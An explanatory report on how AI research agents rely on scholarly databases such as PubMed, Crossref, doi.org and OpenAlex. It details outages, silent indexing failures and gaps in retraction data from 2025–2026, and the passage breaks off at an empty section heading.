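# AI Research Agents and the Fragility of Scholarly Databases

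## How research agents depend on scholarly databases

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to search for sources, read them and write an answer with citations. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists about fifty such systems, including products that Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI released between December 2024 and February 2025. For scientific questions, these agents depend on a small set of shared services: PubMed for medicine, arXiv for physics and computer science, Crossref and OpenAlex for records of papers in every field, and the resolver at doi.org, which turns a paper's permanent identifier into a working link. Any of these services can go down. The databases can also return an incomplete list, omit the fact that a journal has withdrawn a paper, or index a fabricated paper, and the agent bases its answer on whatever they return.

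### Memory, retrieval and repeated search

A language model can answer many questions without searching. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well, and the model can later reproduce much of the content of that text. This stored content is called parametric knowledge. It includes nothing published after training ended, such as a trial from last week, and it does not reliably record which paper a fact came from.

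Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model information that its parameters lack. A search component fetches documents relevant to the question, the program adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Early versions followed a fixed sequence of one search and then one answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Research* that the model in such a system passively consumes whatever the search component delivers. If the search misses the most important trial, no later step searches again.

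A research agent searches, reads, and searches again based on what it has read. Zhang and colleagues divide the work into planning, developing queries, exploring sources and writing the report. In their notation, a plan is a list of sub-questions, P = [s₁, …, sₙ], and the queries for sub-question sᵢ are Qᵢ = M(P, sᵢ, E), where M is the model and E is the evidence collected so far. Unlike plain RAG, the agent uses E to write each new query, so it can follow up a surprising result or a reference. But a bad early result also skews later searches. An agent that finds no trials in its first search may conclude that none exist and move on to weaker kinds of evidence.

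Some agents reach their sources through a web browser, clicking and scrolling as a person would. Others use an API, an interface that lets a program query a database directly. This is faster and returns structured records. Huang and colleagues describe several published agents that use scholarly APIs. Google's Gemini Deep Research uses the arXiv API alongside Google Search. Agent Laboratory, which automates literature reviews, takes abstracts and paper details from arXiv. The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas and writes them up, queries Semantic Scholar to check whether an idea is new. DeepRetrieval learns by trial and error to write better queries for PubMed and for ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials.

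### From a question to a citation

Suppose a physician asks a research agent whether statins lower mortality in people over 75. The agent first uses its model, without needing a database, to split this into smaller questions: which randomised trials enrolled people that old, how many of those people died in each group, and whether anyone has pooled the results.

An agent first depends on an outside service when it sends a search. PubMed's API has a command, ESearch, that takes a query and returns the number of matching records and a list of their identifiers, twenty by default. A further call fetches the records, which are mostly metadata (title, authors, journal, date, identifiers), usually with an abstract. The order of results matters as well as the database's coverage, because an agent that reads only the top twenty of three thousand records never sees the rest. Results can also differ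 between a database's API and its website. In January 2026 the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) announced a new version of ESearch for PubMed Central, its full-text archive, in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Updates to PMC's ESearch and EPost E-utilities APIs Coming in Early February* (2026). The new version would return results that matched those on the archive's website, which had moved to new search technology the previous September.

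After the agent picks out the promising trials, it looks for their full text. It can get free papers from PubMed Central, Europe PMC, or OpenAlex, which serves more than 60 million open PDFs. For the others, it follows the DOI, a permanent identifier such as 10.1177/1758835920922055. The resolver at doi.org looks up the DOI's current web address and forwards the request to the publisher's site, where a paywall may block access. If it does, the agent has only the abstract, which may well leave out the deaths among the oldest patients.

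Next the model drafts a sentence, such as one stating how much statins reduced deaths in a particular group. It does not consult a database at this step, and it can fill a gap in the retrieved text with parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The finished sentence looks the same whether or not it has done so.

To write the reference, the agent needs the paper's authors, title, journal, volume and pages. It can copy these from the PubMed record or request them from Crossref by DOI. The link it includes goes through doi.org again. A careful agent also checks whether the journal has retracted the paper.

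A report with thirty references repeats most of this process thirty times, so small failure rates add up. If each call had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, a run of 50 calls would have at least one failure about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Real failures cluster, however, so an agent may see none on an ordinary day but lose every call to the affected service during an outage.

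### Who runs the services, and which copy from which

| Service | What it holds | Who runs it | Where its records come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Citations and abstracts in biomedicine | National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of NLM | Publishers, directly; NLM's own full-text archives |
| Europe PMC | Life-science abstracts, full texts, preprints, theses | European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), UK | PubMed and PubMed Central, daily; preprint servers |
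| Crossref | Metadata for works whose DOIs it registers | A nonprofit whose members are mostly publishers | Its members; Retraction Watch |
| doi.org | The current web address behind each DOI | The DOI Foundation | Crossref, DataCite and other registration agencies |
| OpenAlex | Records and citation links in all fields | A nonprofit of the same name | Crossref, DataCite, PubMed, arXiv, thousands of repositories |
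| Semantic Scholar | Records and citation links in all fields | Allen Institute for AI | Publishers; open archives, including arXiv and PubMed |
| arXiv | Preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review) in physics, mathematics, computing and nearby fields | Long based at Cornell University | Authors, directly |
| Retraction Watch Database | Retractions, with some corrections and expressions of concern | Crossref owns it; Retraction Watch updates it | Publishers' websites, PubMed, web searches, readers' reports |

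PubMed holds more than 40 million citations, and publishers are the main source of new ones, according to NNLM's *Who Adds Citations to PubMed?* (2025). Publishers send their files directly to NLM rather than through Crossref, so a Crossref outage would not necessarily stop new papers from reaching PubMed. A citation that a publisher enters through NLM's data management system appears in PubMed the next day, according to NCBI's *Welcome to PubMed Data Management*. NLM does use Crossref to match preprints with their later journal versions, running automated checks against the Crossref and Europe PMC APIs, according to *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot*.

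Europe PMC is the closest thing to a backup for PubMed. It copies PubMed's content every day into an independent database at EMBL-EBI, according to its FAQ (Europe PMC, 2025). If PubMed went offline, everything up to the last daily copy should remain searchable, but new PubMed records would stop arriving. Europe PMC also has separate funding, a single grant from 35 research funders, which Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Europe PMC* lists as due for renewal in 2026. An agent that switches between the two services will not get identical results. PubMed searches abstracts, whereas Europe PMC also searches the full text where it has it, so the same query tends to return more papers there. Anyone who wants a local copy can download PubMed's records in bulk, which came as 1,334 files in the 2026 edition.

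Of the services in the table, OpenAlex is the furthest downstream. Its founders started it in 2021 from the final dataset of Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft had discontinued, and it now continuously adds records from the sources described in OpenAlex's *How it's built*. Software compares each incoming record's DOI and other details with the works already in the catalogue. If it finds a match, it adds the record's information to the existing work. If not, the record may become a new work. The catalogue holds about 465 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Attributes*, including about 190 million lower-quality records that API searches leave out unless the user requests them.

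The records for a paper in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar often trace back to a single file from the publisher, so a mistake in that file will appear in all three. An agent's builder can easily miss this and treat matching dates and author lists as independent confirmation. Copies protect much better against outages than against errors. OpenAlex, for example, keeps its own data and can still answer queries while Crossref is down.

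DOI links in PubMed records, Crossref records and printed reference lists all go through the resolver at doi.org, whichever agency registered the DOI. The resolver is a single point of failure for these links, meaning that none of them would work if it went down. The papers would still be on the publishers' sites, but an agent with only a DOI would have to find the paper's address some other way.

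Usage limits can interrupt a research agent even when the database is working. OpenAlex now describes itself as "built for agents, scripts, and spreadsheets" in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), and it charges by use. According to its price list, a free account covers unlimited lookups of single records, and 1,000 searches or 100 PDF downloads a day. An agent that reads widely can use up the PDF allowance within a few questions.

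### How a retraction travels

Journals use three main kinds of notice when a paper's status changes after publication. A retraction withdraws the whole paper, so readers should no longer rely on it. A correction, or erratum, changes part of the text while the rest stands. An expression of concern is an editor's warning that a paper may be unreliable. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* explains that editors sometimes issue one when they have serious doubts about a paper but too little information to retract it until an institution finishes investigating.

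NLM's labels group different kinds of events together. Under the rules in *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, NLM applies the same retraction label to honest error and to fraud, and it files the withdrawal of a single graph or table as an erratum.

If a journal retracts one of the statin trials, an agent can learn of it by two main routes. One is through PubMed. The publisher submits a citation for the retraction notice, and NLM marks the original as a "Retracted Publication" and links the two records. Europe PMC can pick up the change in its daily copy of PubMed. Corrections follow the same route but are easier to overlook. When the error is in the body of the article, NLM links the notice to the record but leaves the abstract unchanged, so an agent that reads abstracts and ignores links will miss the correction.

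The other route is through Crossref, where the publisher is supposed to deposit a record of the notice that points to the retracted paper's DOI. Many publishers never do. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, built its database to fill this gap. Its staff search publishers' websites and PubMed and check every entry by hand. When Crossref acquired the database in September 2023, Crossref had records of about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch had 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together they covered roughly 50,000 retractions, allowing for overlap. Publishers had therefore reported fewer than three in ten of the known retractions to Crossref, whose records other services use.

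Crossref has since added both sets to its API, with a field that shows whether each notice came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. The database has grown to more than 65,000 retractions, by Retraction Watch's count. Its coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, so an agent that relies on it is more likely to miss these notices than a retraction.

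From there the notice passes to OpenAlex, which uses the Retraction Watch data to mark works as retracted. Errors can enter at this last step even when the original record is correct. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, told OpenAlex users that until March 2024 the database had labelled about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, traced the fault to the design of the field, which reduced several kinds of notice in accurate Crossref metadata to a single yes or no. An agent that discarded every paper marked as retracted would have lost sound work too. NISO, a US standards body, has worked on a common practice for passing such notices to human and machine readers. Schneider (2023), in *Last call for public comments*, described the draft.

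### Visible and silent failures

Failures of these services can be classified by what the agent receives. A visible failure comes with a signal, such as an error code or a timeout. If PubMed responds to the agent's statin query with code 503, "service unavailable", the agent can wait and try again, search Europe PMC instead, or tell the physician that the search failed. PubMed had failures in March 2025, as did Crossref, doi.org and OpenAlex in 2026.

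A silent failure looks like a normal answer. Suppose PubMed is rebuilding its index and for an hour covers only half its records. A query that should return 31 trials returns 14, with the usual success code. The agent then reports that 14 trials have examined the question. Every reference is real and every link works, so the physician who asked has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Ordinary software can make a failed search look like one that found nothing. A layer of code between the database and the model makes the calls and passes on the results. If that code returns an empty list whenever a call fails, a 503 error during a search for papers on statins reaches the model as "no papers found", which looks like a genuine search result.

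Databases record only the retraction notices they have received, so gaps in their retraction data are easy to miss. Science Editor (2024), describing how incomplete Crossref's records had been, warned that the absence of a notice does not show that a paper still stands. OpenAlex's retraction field has the same limit. It is true when a work is "known to be retracted", so an agent that receives the value false cannot tell whether the paper is in good standing or was retracted without the notice reaching the database.

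## The PubMed outage of March 2025 and the government shutdown that followed

On the weekend of 1 and 2 March 2025, people in many countries could not open PubMed. NLM, which runs the database, belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, so PubMed depends on one government for its money, staff and network. PubMed handled about 10 million searches a day that year, according to Albers, Rebholz-Schuhmann and Förstner in *Wenn PubMed ausfällt* (2025). *PubMed* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2025) quotes NLM's own figures of 3.5 million users on a typical weekday and 5.5 million searches a day through the website alone. Searches by programs may account for part of the difference.

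### When PubMed went down, and why

Accounts differ on the date and length of the outage. Jan Schaumann reported the fault to a mailing list for people who run internet name servers at 8:44 p.m. US Eastern time on Saturday, 1 March (Schaumann (2025), in *nih.gov NS only answers TCP queries*). In an answer to members of parliament, the German government also gives 1 March and says PubMed was working normally again from 2 March (the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherung der Resilienz und Unabhängigkeit von US-amerikanischen Datenbanken für die medizinische Forschung* (2026)). An anonymous forum post, *Have they come for PubMed next?*, reports that it was back by 1:45 p.m. on Sunday after at least 12 hours. Albers and colleagues write of several hours, and heise online's *The PubMed Trap* of a whole day. An encyclopedia article on LIMSWiki dates the outage to 4 March, probably because *Nature* published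 its news story that day. The outage most likely began on Saturday and ended on Sunday, after half a day or somewhat more.

The fault seems to have been in the system computers use to look up PubMed's address. To open a site whose name ends in nih.gov, a computer first gets the site's numerical address from one of NIH's name servers. Most of these requests travel by UDP, a fast method that sends a single message without setting up a connection. Computers usually switch to TCP, a slower method, only when an answer is too long for UDP. Schaumann queried NIH's three name servers both ways, and all three replied over TCP but none replied over UDP. PubMed itself may have been running the whole time, even though most computers could not find it.

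In the same thread, Bortzmeyer (2025) reasoned that the network connection and the name-server software must both have been working, since TCP queries got through. He guessed that someone reviewing the firewall had decided UDP was dangerous and blocked it. A researcher's blog post, Science Surf's *Pubmed already dying?* (2025), first raised the possibility of an attack but two days later also settled on a misconfigured firewall. Both were inferring the cause from outside NIH. By Monday morning the servers were answering normally, and Schaumann did not expect NIH to publish an explanation. Ten months later the German government still had no information about the cause.

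PubMed's API address also ends in nih.gov, so a research agent's searches would have failed in the same way, with a connection error. Retrying for a few minutes would not have helped, but switching to Europe PMC could have.

### Why many researchers suspected politics

In its first six weeks, the Trump administration had frozen NIH funds and taken down web pages of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and people who used PubMed every day were already watching for signs of trouble. In February a medical librarian wrote in WHSLA's *What if We Can't Rely on PubMed?* (2025) that every brief error now prompted the thought "This is the end." A few days before the outage, the news site MedPage Today ran *Will They Come for PubMed Next?* by Katie Suleta (2025), who teaches research methods to new physicians. The essay listed five ways the administration could interfere with the database,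 the first of which was to take it offline.

On the Saturday of the outage, news broke that Francis Collins, a former director of NIH, was leaving the agency. Mitchell (2025), another contributor to the mailing list, suspected a connection and called the outage a "layer-9" problem, an engineers' joke that adds politics to the numbered layers of a network. Schaumann wondered whether DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, was involved. Neither had evidence beyond the timing. The firewall theory explains how PubMed became unreachable, but not who changed the setting or why. A hurried change by an understaffed team would fit both accounts.

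Some users feared that PubMed would come back with records missing. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden could check because its library keeps a local copy of PubMed's records from 1995 onwards and updates it weekly. On 13 March, the library's *Statement from the University Library regarding PubMed and the political situation* (2025) reported no sign of unusual deletions. PubMed normally removes about 200 to 500 records a week. Most are duplicates, according to *About Pubservatory*, in which the German National Library of Medicine (ZB MED) describes the public tool it built to log PubMed's additions and deletions.

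Comparing PubMed with Europe PMC also raised worries about censorship. Albers and colleagues cite a search for "transgender access sexual health" that returned over 16,000 results in Europe PMC and 1,385 in PubMed. This difference is weak evidence, because Europe PMC's full-text search tends to return more results on any subject.

### A planned outage and a 43-day shutdown

PubMed's next long interruption was planned. On 11 July 2025, NLM (2025) announced maintenance on its data centre, starting at 9 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 25 July and lasting 24 hours or longer. The maintenance would affect APIs and "programmatic services" as well as the website, and NLM promised full service by Monday, 28 July. In *PubMed and NLM Resources Scheduled Maintenace*, hospital librarian Suelzer (2025) pointed staff to copies of MEDLINE available through two companies that sell access, Ovid and EBSCO. MEDLINE,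 the core of PubMed, contains articles that NLM labels by subject, from journals it selects for quality. With two weeks' warning, the builder of an agent could have arranged to use one of these copies or postponed long jobs.

Much of the US government closed for 43 days from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. PubMed stayed online. Publishers kept sending in new articles and software kept adding and indexing them, but NLM stopped adding new journals, according to The BMJ's *PubMed is running on autopilot during shutdown* (2025). A banner on the homepage saying that the information "may not be up to date" alarmed many visitors, though NIH had used the same wording in earlier shutdowns. An agent querying the API would probably not have seen the banner.

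Services that needed staff did worse. NLM stopped lending documents through DOCLINE, the system medical libraries use to borrow articles from one another. McGill Library's *Health Information on Hold* (2025) describes how borrowers had to wait for the government to reopen if NLM held the only copy.

In late October the University of Wisconsin's web team found that PubMed's RSS feeds, which let other websites display lists of new papers automatically, were returning server errors. According to WiscWeb's *Important update for users of RSS feeds/PubMed* (2025), visitors to those websites saw either a message that the feed was unavailable or one that the latest publications might not yet appear because of "PubMed processing times". The second message made a broken feed look like an ordinary delay. It is unclear whether the shutdown caused the fault.

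An earlier shutdown, in October 2013, did more damage to the copies of PubMed that other organisations keep. In *PubMed During US Government Shutdowns*, Bastian (2025) found a record from NLM showing that it exported no update files for 16 days. PubMed stayed online throughout, but organisations that relied on those files received nothing new, and any program searching their copies would have missed the new records without an error to signal the gap.

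### Who chooses the journals

NLM also made a lasting change in 2025 to how journals get into MEDLINE. Since 1987, a committee of outside scientists and medical librarians, with fifteen members by 2025, had advised it on which journals to accept. NLM's *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process* now states that the committee "was terminated in 2025". *Modernizing Journal Selection at the National Library of Medicine* (2025), NLM's announcement of 8 September, gave the library's aims as greater transparency and efficiency.

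At least two outside consultants, usually a scientist and a librarian, now review each journal. In *MEDLINE*, eagledawg (2025), a blogger who works in academic health sciences, compared the rules before and after the change. The July version named the director of NLM as the final decision-maker, but the September version did not name anyone.

Hilda Bastian, who worked on PubMed projects at NLM from 2011 to 2018, argued that the new system makes it much easier to politicise the choice of journals. A director can overrule two consultants without replacing a committee or dealing with its unpredictable members. *Open access (15) PubMed and PubMed Central (5)* (Winker, 2025) quotes a post in which Bastian also pointed out that NLM has used consultants for years to select open-access journals for PubMed Central, whose articles also appear in PubMed. The director also had the final say under the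 old rules. The change makes interference easier because it removes a public body that a director would have had to override openly, but it does not show that any interference has happened.

The figures so far are inconclusive. According to NLM's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics*, NLM evaluated 145 journals and passed 11 in the year to September 2025, down from 269 and 37 the year before. The 8 percent pass rate was the lowest since at least 2012, but it is based on few journals, and NLM attributes the drop in evaluations to the change of process. Selection has since resumed, and NLM's *Journals Recently Accepted for Inclusion in MEDLINE* listed nine additions over the year to July 2026.

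A research agent can detect an outage more easily than a change in how NLM selects journals for MEDLINE. If NLM rejected a sound journal for political reasons, searches limited to MEDLINE would omit its papers but still look complete, and every copy of MEDLINE would have the same gap.

### What the copies can replace

IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, worked out what researchers could use if PubMed closed. Its paper, *Information retrieval in uncertain times* (2025), distinguishes what PubMed has already released from papers still to come. Several services hold the existing material, but far fewer could keep up with new papers on their own.

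| Fallback | Cost | What it holds | Where its new records come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe PMC | Free | PubMed's archive, plus preprints and full texts | Largely PubMed |
| MEDLINE through Ovid or EBSCO | Subscription | The MEDLINE archive | NLM |
| LIVIVO, ZB MED's search portal | Free | PubMed's archive, plus other life-science sources | PubMed, its most important source; Crossref and others |
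| Embase | Subscription | Biomedical papers, including journals that MEDLINE lacks | Its own indexing; MEDLINE for some journals |
| Lens, a search engine run by an Australian nonprofit | Free | Papers in all fields | Crossref, PubMed and others |

Any of the first three is a good substitute during an outage of a few hours or days, but all three would lose their main source of records if PubMed stopped releasing them. Europe PMC is also tied to the United States because NIH partly funds its host institute, as Albers and colleagues note. IQWiG was also unsure whether Europe PMC's agreements to receive PubMed's data would last.

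Embase and Crossref could supply most new papers without MEDLINE. IQWiG compared their journal lists with the 5,264 journals in MEDLINE in April 2025. Embase indexes 64 percent of those journals itself and takes others from MEDLINE, so it would lose the others if MEDLINE shut down. Crossref covers 94 percent, and the two together cover 96 percent, leaving out 213 journals.

IQWiG considers finding papers a bigger problem than coverage, because a paper can be in a database and still be hard to find. NLM labels MEDLINE articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary that lets one search term find papers that use different words for the same thing. Librarians have also spent decades writing and testing search filters for MEDLINE, such as filters for randomised trials. Neither transfers well to other databases. Lens was the only free search engine for Crossref data that met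 IQWiG's requirements for a systematic search, but IQWiG found that it had weak abstracts and language data and an interface that sometimes failed. An agent that switched from PubMed to Crossref data would need to rewrite its queries and would probably miss papers that both databases contain.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register that NLM also runs, would be harder to replace. The World Health Organization's search portal copies the register's basic entries but leaves out trial results and attached documents.

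### The dispute in Germany

By the end of 2025, German politicians were arguing about whether these copies were enough. In December, the Green group in the Bundestag asked the government what it had done about the March outage. The government replied in January 2026 that it had taken no special measures, because Europe PMC and LIVIVO had kept PubMed's existing contents searchable. But it conceded that free access to US medical databases could no longer be taken for granted. It had also set aside about €30 million to rescue endangered research data, with the German Research Foundation (DFG) distributing the money.

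ZB MED, which runs one of the two services the government was relying on, disagreed in a commentary that "supplements and corrects" the government's answers (ZB MED's *Commentary on the German government's responses to a minor interpellation* (2026)). According to heise online, it argues that LIVIVO and Europe PMC only reuse what PubMed currently supplies, so if that supply ended they would have only the records they already held.

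The government was right about March 2025, when PubMed was down for a day at most and a mirror held almost everything a user could want, but ZB MED is right about a longer failure. PubMed grew by nearly a million records a year in the 2010s, or roughly 2,700 a day, according to LIMSWiki. At that rate, a mirror that received no new records for a month would lack some 80,000 papers. That is only 0.2 percent of the database, so a general question about statins would get much the same answer, but nearly all of that month's trials would be missing.

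ZB MED's own solution is the Open Life Science Publications Database (OLSPub), which would collect records directly from publishers. If too few publishers took part, it would fall back on Crossref, which has records for about 90 percent of what enters PubMed, according to Absolutely Maybe's *Germany's Plan for an Open and Independent PubMed Safety Net*. ZB MED also plans to rebuild some of PubMed's API functions, so existing programs might need few changes to use OLSPub.

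The DFG has turned OLSPub down twice. Albers and colleagues, who lead the project, report that reviewers of the first proposal liked the technical design but wanted a better governance structure. According to heise online, reviewers also asked for closer cooperation with NLM, although the project is meant to reduce dependence on it. In February 2026, ZB MED began asking the public for donations towards the €2 million it needs (*Uniting to Protect Medical Knowledge*, 2026).

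PubMed has remained in service. IQWiG reviewed the months from August to December 2025 and found only brief interruptions and isolated error messages, with minimal effects on literature searches. NLM had no permanent director at the end of 2025, but Peter Embí took up the post on 10 September 2026, according to Newsroom America. Two weeks later NIH (2026) launched Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that shows PubMed users publications closely related to a paper.

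## Failures at Crossref, doi.org and OpenAlex in 2026

Nonprofits run Crossref, doi.org and OpenAlex, so the political worries around PubMed's outage hardly apply to them. Traffic surges disrupted doi.org and Crossref in 2026, and probably OpenAlex too. Crossref also had a series of faults in which its API responded as usual but left out papers or retraction notices.

### Six hours without OpenAlex

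OpenAlex's API was down for about six hours on the morning of 26 January 2026. Jason Priem, OpenAlex's founder and chief executive, apologised the next day in *Following up on yesterday's API outage* (2026). An agent searching OpenAlex that morning would have received errors or no reply, so the failure would have been detectable. The agent could not easily have determined whether the fault was OpenAlex's or its own, because OpenAlex launched its public status page only after the outage.

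Priem did not name a cause. OpenAlex increased its web server processes from about 160 to 380 to handle traffic spikes, which suggests that the API had run out of capacity. But it also began setting up automated tests to run after every software release, so a faulty release may have contributed. Priem conceded that OpenAlex had fallen behind on testing and monitoring.

### Three hours without Crossref's DOIs

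CNRI, a US nonprofit, operates the servers behind doi.org for the DOI Foundation. On 17 March 2026, after more than an hour of heavy traffic, the four servers that handle Crossref's DOIs all became unstable at about 06:30 UTC. The DOI Foundation published an account of the next three hours. Pingoru, a website that tracks other services' status pages, reproduces that account in *The DOI Foundation incident* (2026).

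A first alert went out at 06:38, but the engineers began investigating only after a second one at 07:39. They restarted the servers, which failed again almost immediately under the traffic. Tighter rate limits did not reduce the load enough. Adding resources to each server did not help either, because the servers could not handle any more network connections. While arranging for extra servers, the engineers noticed that the source of the surge could be identified by its User-Agent, the text that names the program making a request. They blocked that name, and service was back to normal by 09:30. They acknowledged that they could have ended the outage much earlier by checking the User-Agent first.

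The engineers suspect a cascade, in which one server failed and its share of the requests overloaded the next. The size of the surge does not fully explain the failure, because traffic was perhaps five times its usual level, which doi.org handles fairly often.

An agent that followed a Crossref DOI that morning received the message "DOI Cannot Connect to Server", according to Crossref (2026). DOIs from other registration agencies still worked, so an agent checking its references would have seen links to journal articles fail while links to arXiv preprints, whose DOIs come from DataCite, opened normally. If it treated every broken link as a sign of an invented reference, it would have rejected real papers. The resolver returns a different message, "DOI Not Found", for a DOI that does not exist, so an agent that read the message could have distinguished the outage from a nonexistent DOI. It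 could probably have confirmed each paper's title and authors through Crossref's metadata API, which Crossref did not list among the affected services.

During the outage, publishers also could not register new DOIs or update old ones, and this lasted longer than the broken links. Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* (2026) explains that its system kept expired login sessions after the servers recovered, so registration returned to normal only at about 10:18, after staff had restarted the affected machines. Until Crossref reprocessed the failed submissions, a search for the newest papers would have missed some of that morning's without returning an error.

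Later surges at doi.org did less damage. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, traffic in one region rose to between 20 and 25 times normal, according to the DOI Foundation's account in Pingoru's *Is The DOI Foundation down?*. The resolver rejects some requests when it is overloaded, and most of the legitimate ones it rejected that night were automated. In the worst half-hour it received about 4 million requests from ordinary users and rejected 172,000 from their programs, or roughly 4 percent. At that rate, an agent checking thirty references would have lost one or two links. Someone opening the same links in a browser would probably have seen either no error or one that disappeared when they reloaded the page. A briefer spike in October 2025 reached about 150 times normal traffic and caused up to 80,000 failed requests, by the Foundation's estimate in Pingoru's *The DOI Foundation Outage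 History*.

To control such surges, doi.org relies on Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web. When Cloudflare had network problems on 18 November 2025, many DOI links became very slow or returned errors (Crossref, *Cloudflare network problems affecting DOI.org resolution*, 2025). An agent's fallback may also use Cloudflare, so both could fail together.

### One user slows down Crossref

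Crossref divides the users of its API into pools. Anyone can use the public pool without identifying themselves. Users who include an email address in their requests get the "polite" pool, which has higher limits. Subscribers to Metadata Plus, a paid service, have their own pool.

On 22 June 2026 Crossref announced that a single user was sending a very large number of requests and using "various strategies to get around our rate limits". The requests slowed both free pools, so giving an email address did not protect an agent from the slowdown. Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026) also lists two short periods early the next morning when the public API went down. For an agent, the main effect would have been slow replies and perhaps timeouts. The slowdown also reached Crossmark, the service behind the button on many publishers' pages that shows whether a journal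 has corrected or retracted a paper. Crossref closed the incident on 24 June.

The paid pool was not on the list of affected services, but it had its own failure on 5 October. For 36 minutes it answered valid requests with code 401, "access denied", because of a bug in a software release, according to Pingoru's *Crossref Outage History*. The error was visible but misleading, because a 401 normally means that a key is wrong or has expired. An agent would have had good reason to blame its own settings.

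### Missing papers and late retractions

Crossref's API stopped adding new records on 29 April 2026. Publishers could still register papers, but the papers did not reach the index that the API searches. Crossref announced the fault on 2 May, had indexing working again by 4 May and closed the incident a day later (Crossref, *REST API Indexing Stalled since April 29th. Impacts on downstream services*, 2026).

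An agent querying Crossref during those days would have received a normal success code and a list of real papers. It would have missed little on the question about statins in people over 75, but if asked about a trial from that week, it could have reported that no such paper existed. It would also have missed any retraction notice that a publisher registered in those days, because each notice is a separate record.

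The agent could have detected that indexing had stopped, but only with a test unrelated to the user's question. Crossref grew from 120 million to about 180 million records over five years, or roughly 33,000 a day. If a query for everything registered since the previous day returns nothing, indexing has almost certainly stopped. Crossref's status page would not have helped before 2 May.

The metadata file that Crossref subscribers can download each month had the same gap. The April edition was missing one or two days of records until Crossref issued a corrected version on 7 May.

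A partial failure is harder to catch. In July and August 2025, a small percentage of new records failed to reach Crossref's API, and Crossref took seven weeks to close the incident. On 4 August it announced that no July records should still be missing. A week later it found that the fault was also affecting papers registered in August. Later that month staff resubmitted more than 700,000 records in one batch, according to Crossref's *Some indexing of metadata failing at the REST API* (2025). On most days of the incident, a check for the previous day's records would have shown nothing wrong, because most papers were still getting through. Indexing failed again on 12 September 2025, and staff resubmitted the missing records four days later (Crossref's *Metadata Indexing Failure on the REST API* (2025)).

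The fault of 29 May 2026 matters more for an agent that checks whether its sources have been retracted. Crossref reported delays in updating several fields, including citation counts and the retractions it receives from Retraction Watch. If a journal had just retracted one of the statin trials, the agent could have found no sign of it in Crossref's record, though it might have found PubMed's separate retraction label. Crossref put a fix in place about two hours after its first announcement, but its *Degraded service on REST API* (2026) does not give the date when the delays began or how far behind the retractions were.

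In July the API began to return incomplete lists. Crossref delivers a long list one page at a time, and each page comes with a cursor, a marker that the program sends back to get the next page. On 2 July several users reported that these sequences of pages were finishing early (Crossref's *Cursor requests not returning all results in the REST API* (2026)). A program would treat the early finish as the end of the list unless it compared the number of records it had collected with the total number of matches, which the API gives with each page. An agent that reads only the first twenty results never requests a second page, so it would not have encountered the fault.

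Five days later, on 7 July, ordinary searches began to fail too. Requests for lists were "intermittently not returning all matching metadata records", according to Crossref's *Degraded performance in the REST API public and polite pools* (2026). Crossref fixed the fault nearly twenty hours after announcing it. Of the 2026 faults, this is the hardest for an agent to deal with, since it could affect a single short search. Counting records may not have helped, because the total could also have been wrong. Repeating the search offered the best chance of detecting the fault, since the same query may return different results when a fault is intermittent, but few agents have a reason to repeat a query that appears to have succeeded.

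OpenAlex also had long-lasting gaps. In early 2026 it found that its software had extracted about 3 million abstracts from publishers' pages since 2024 but never passed them to the API, as it told users at its town hall that spring. An agent that chose papers by their abstracts would have tended to overlook the affected papers. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) used more than 13 million articles from large commercial publishers to study a decline in data on authors' institutions. The main cause was probably that publishers gave Crossref too little of this information, though technical problems during OpenAlex's move to new software seem to have contributed. When this data is missing, a search for one university's papers omits some of them.

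Users found several of these faults before the operators did. Readers' complaints led Crossref to the cursor problem, and members and users kept reporting missing records in August 2025. A researcher who searches for a paper they have already read will notice if it is missing. An agent usually has no such expectation and does not report the problem. A configuration change also disrupted Crossref's own channel for complaints. From 11 May until someone pointed out the fault on 10 June, Crossref stored reports of unregistered DOIs but did not send them to publishers.

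Paying subscribers did not always find out sooner either. On 15 September 2026 Crossref changed how it matches funders' names to identifiers, but the new matches never reached the paid Metadata Plus API. Staff noticed five weeks later, on 21 October. Crossref listed no further incidents from 30 October to 13 November.

### What the incident totals count

Pingoru's monthly totals make Crossref look much less reliable than it was. They show an open incident for 24 percent of the hours in May 2026, 23 percent in June and 16 percent in July, but Crossref often monitors a repaired system for days before closing an incident. Crossref fixed the fault of 29 May within hours but kept the incident open for a week, which accounts for about 114 of June's 165 incident hours. Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2026) lists the March outage as lasting 12 hours and 6 minutes, although DOI links were broken for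 about three hours.

Of the 29 hours in October's total, 25 are for a tool that publishers use only for testing, even though that tool was working again within about four hours of going down. The total appears to leave out the missing funder matches, an incident that stayed open for more than seven days but that Pingoru classed only as a "notice".

The totals can also be too low. Pingoru counts downtime only from when the operator announces a problem, so it leaves out the three days between 29 April and 2 May. Silent failures are dangerous in the hours before the announcement, because nobody can look them up yet.

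### Whose traffic it is

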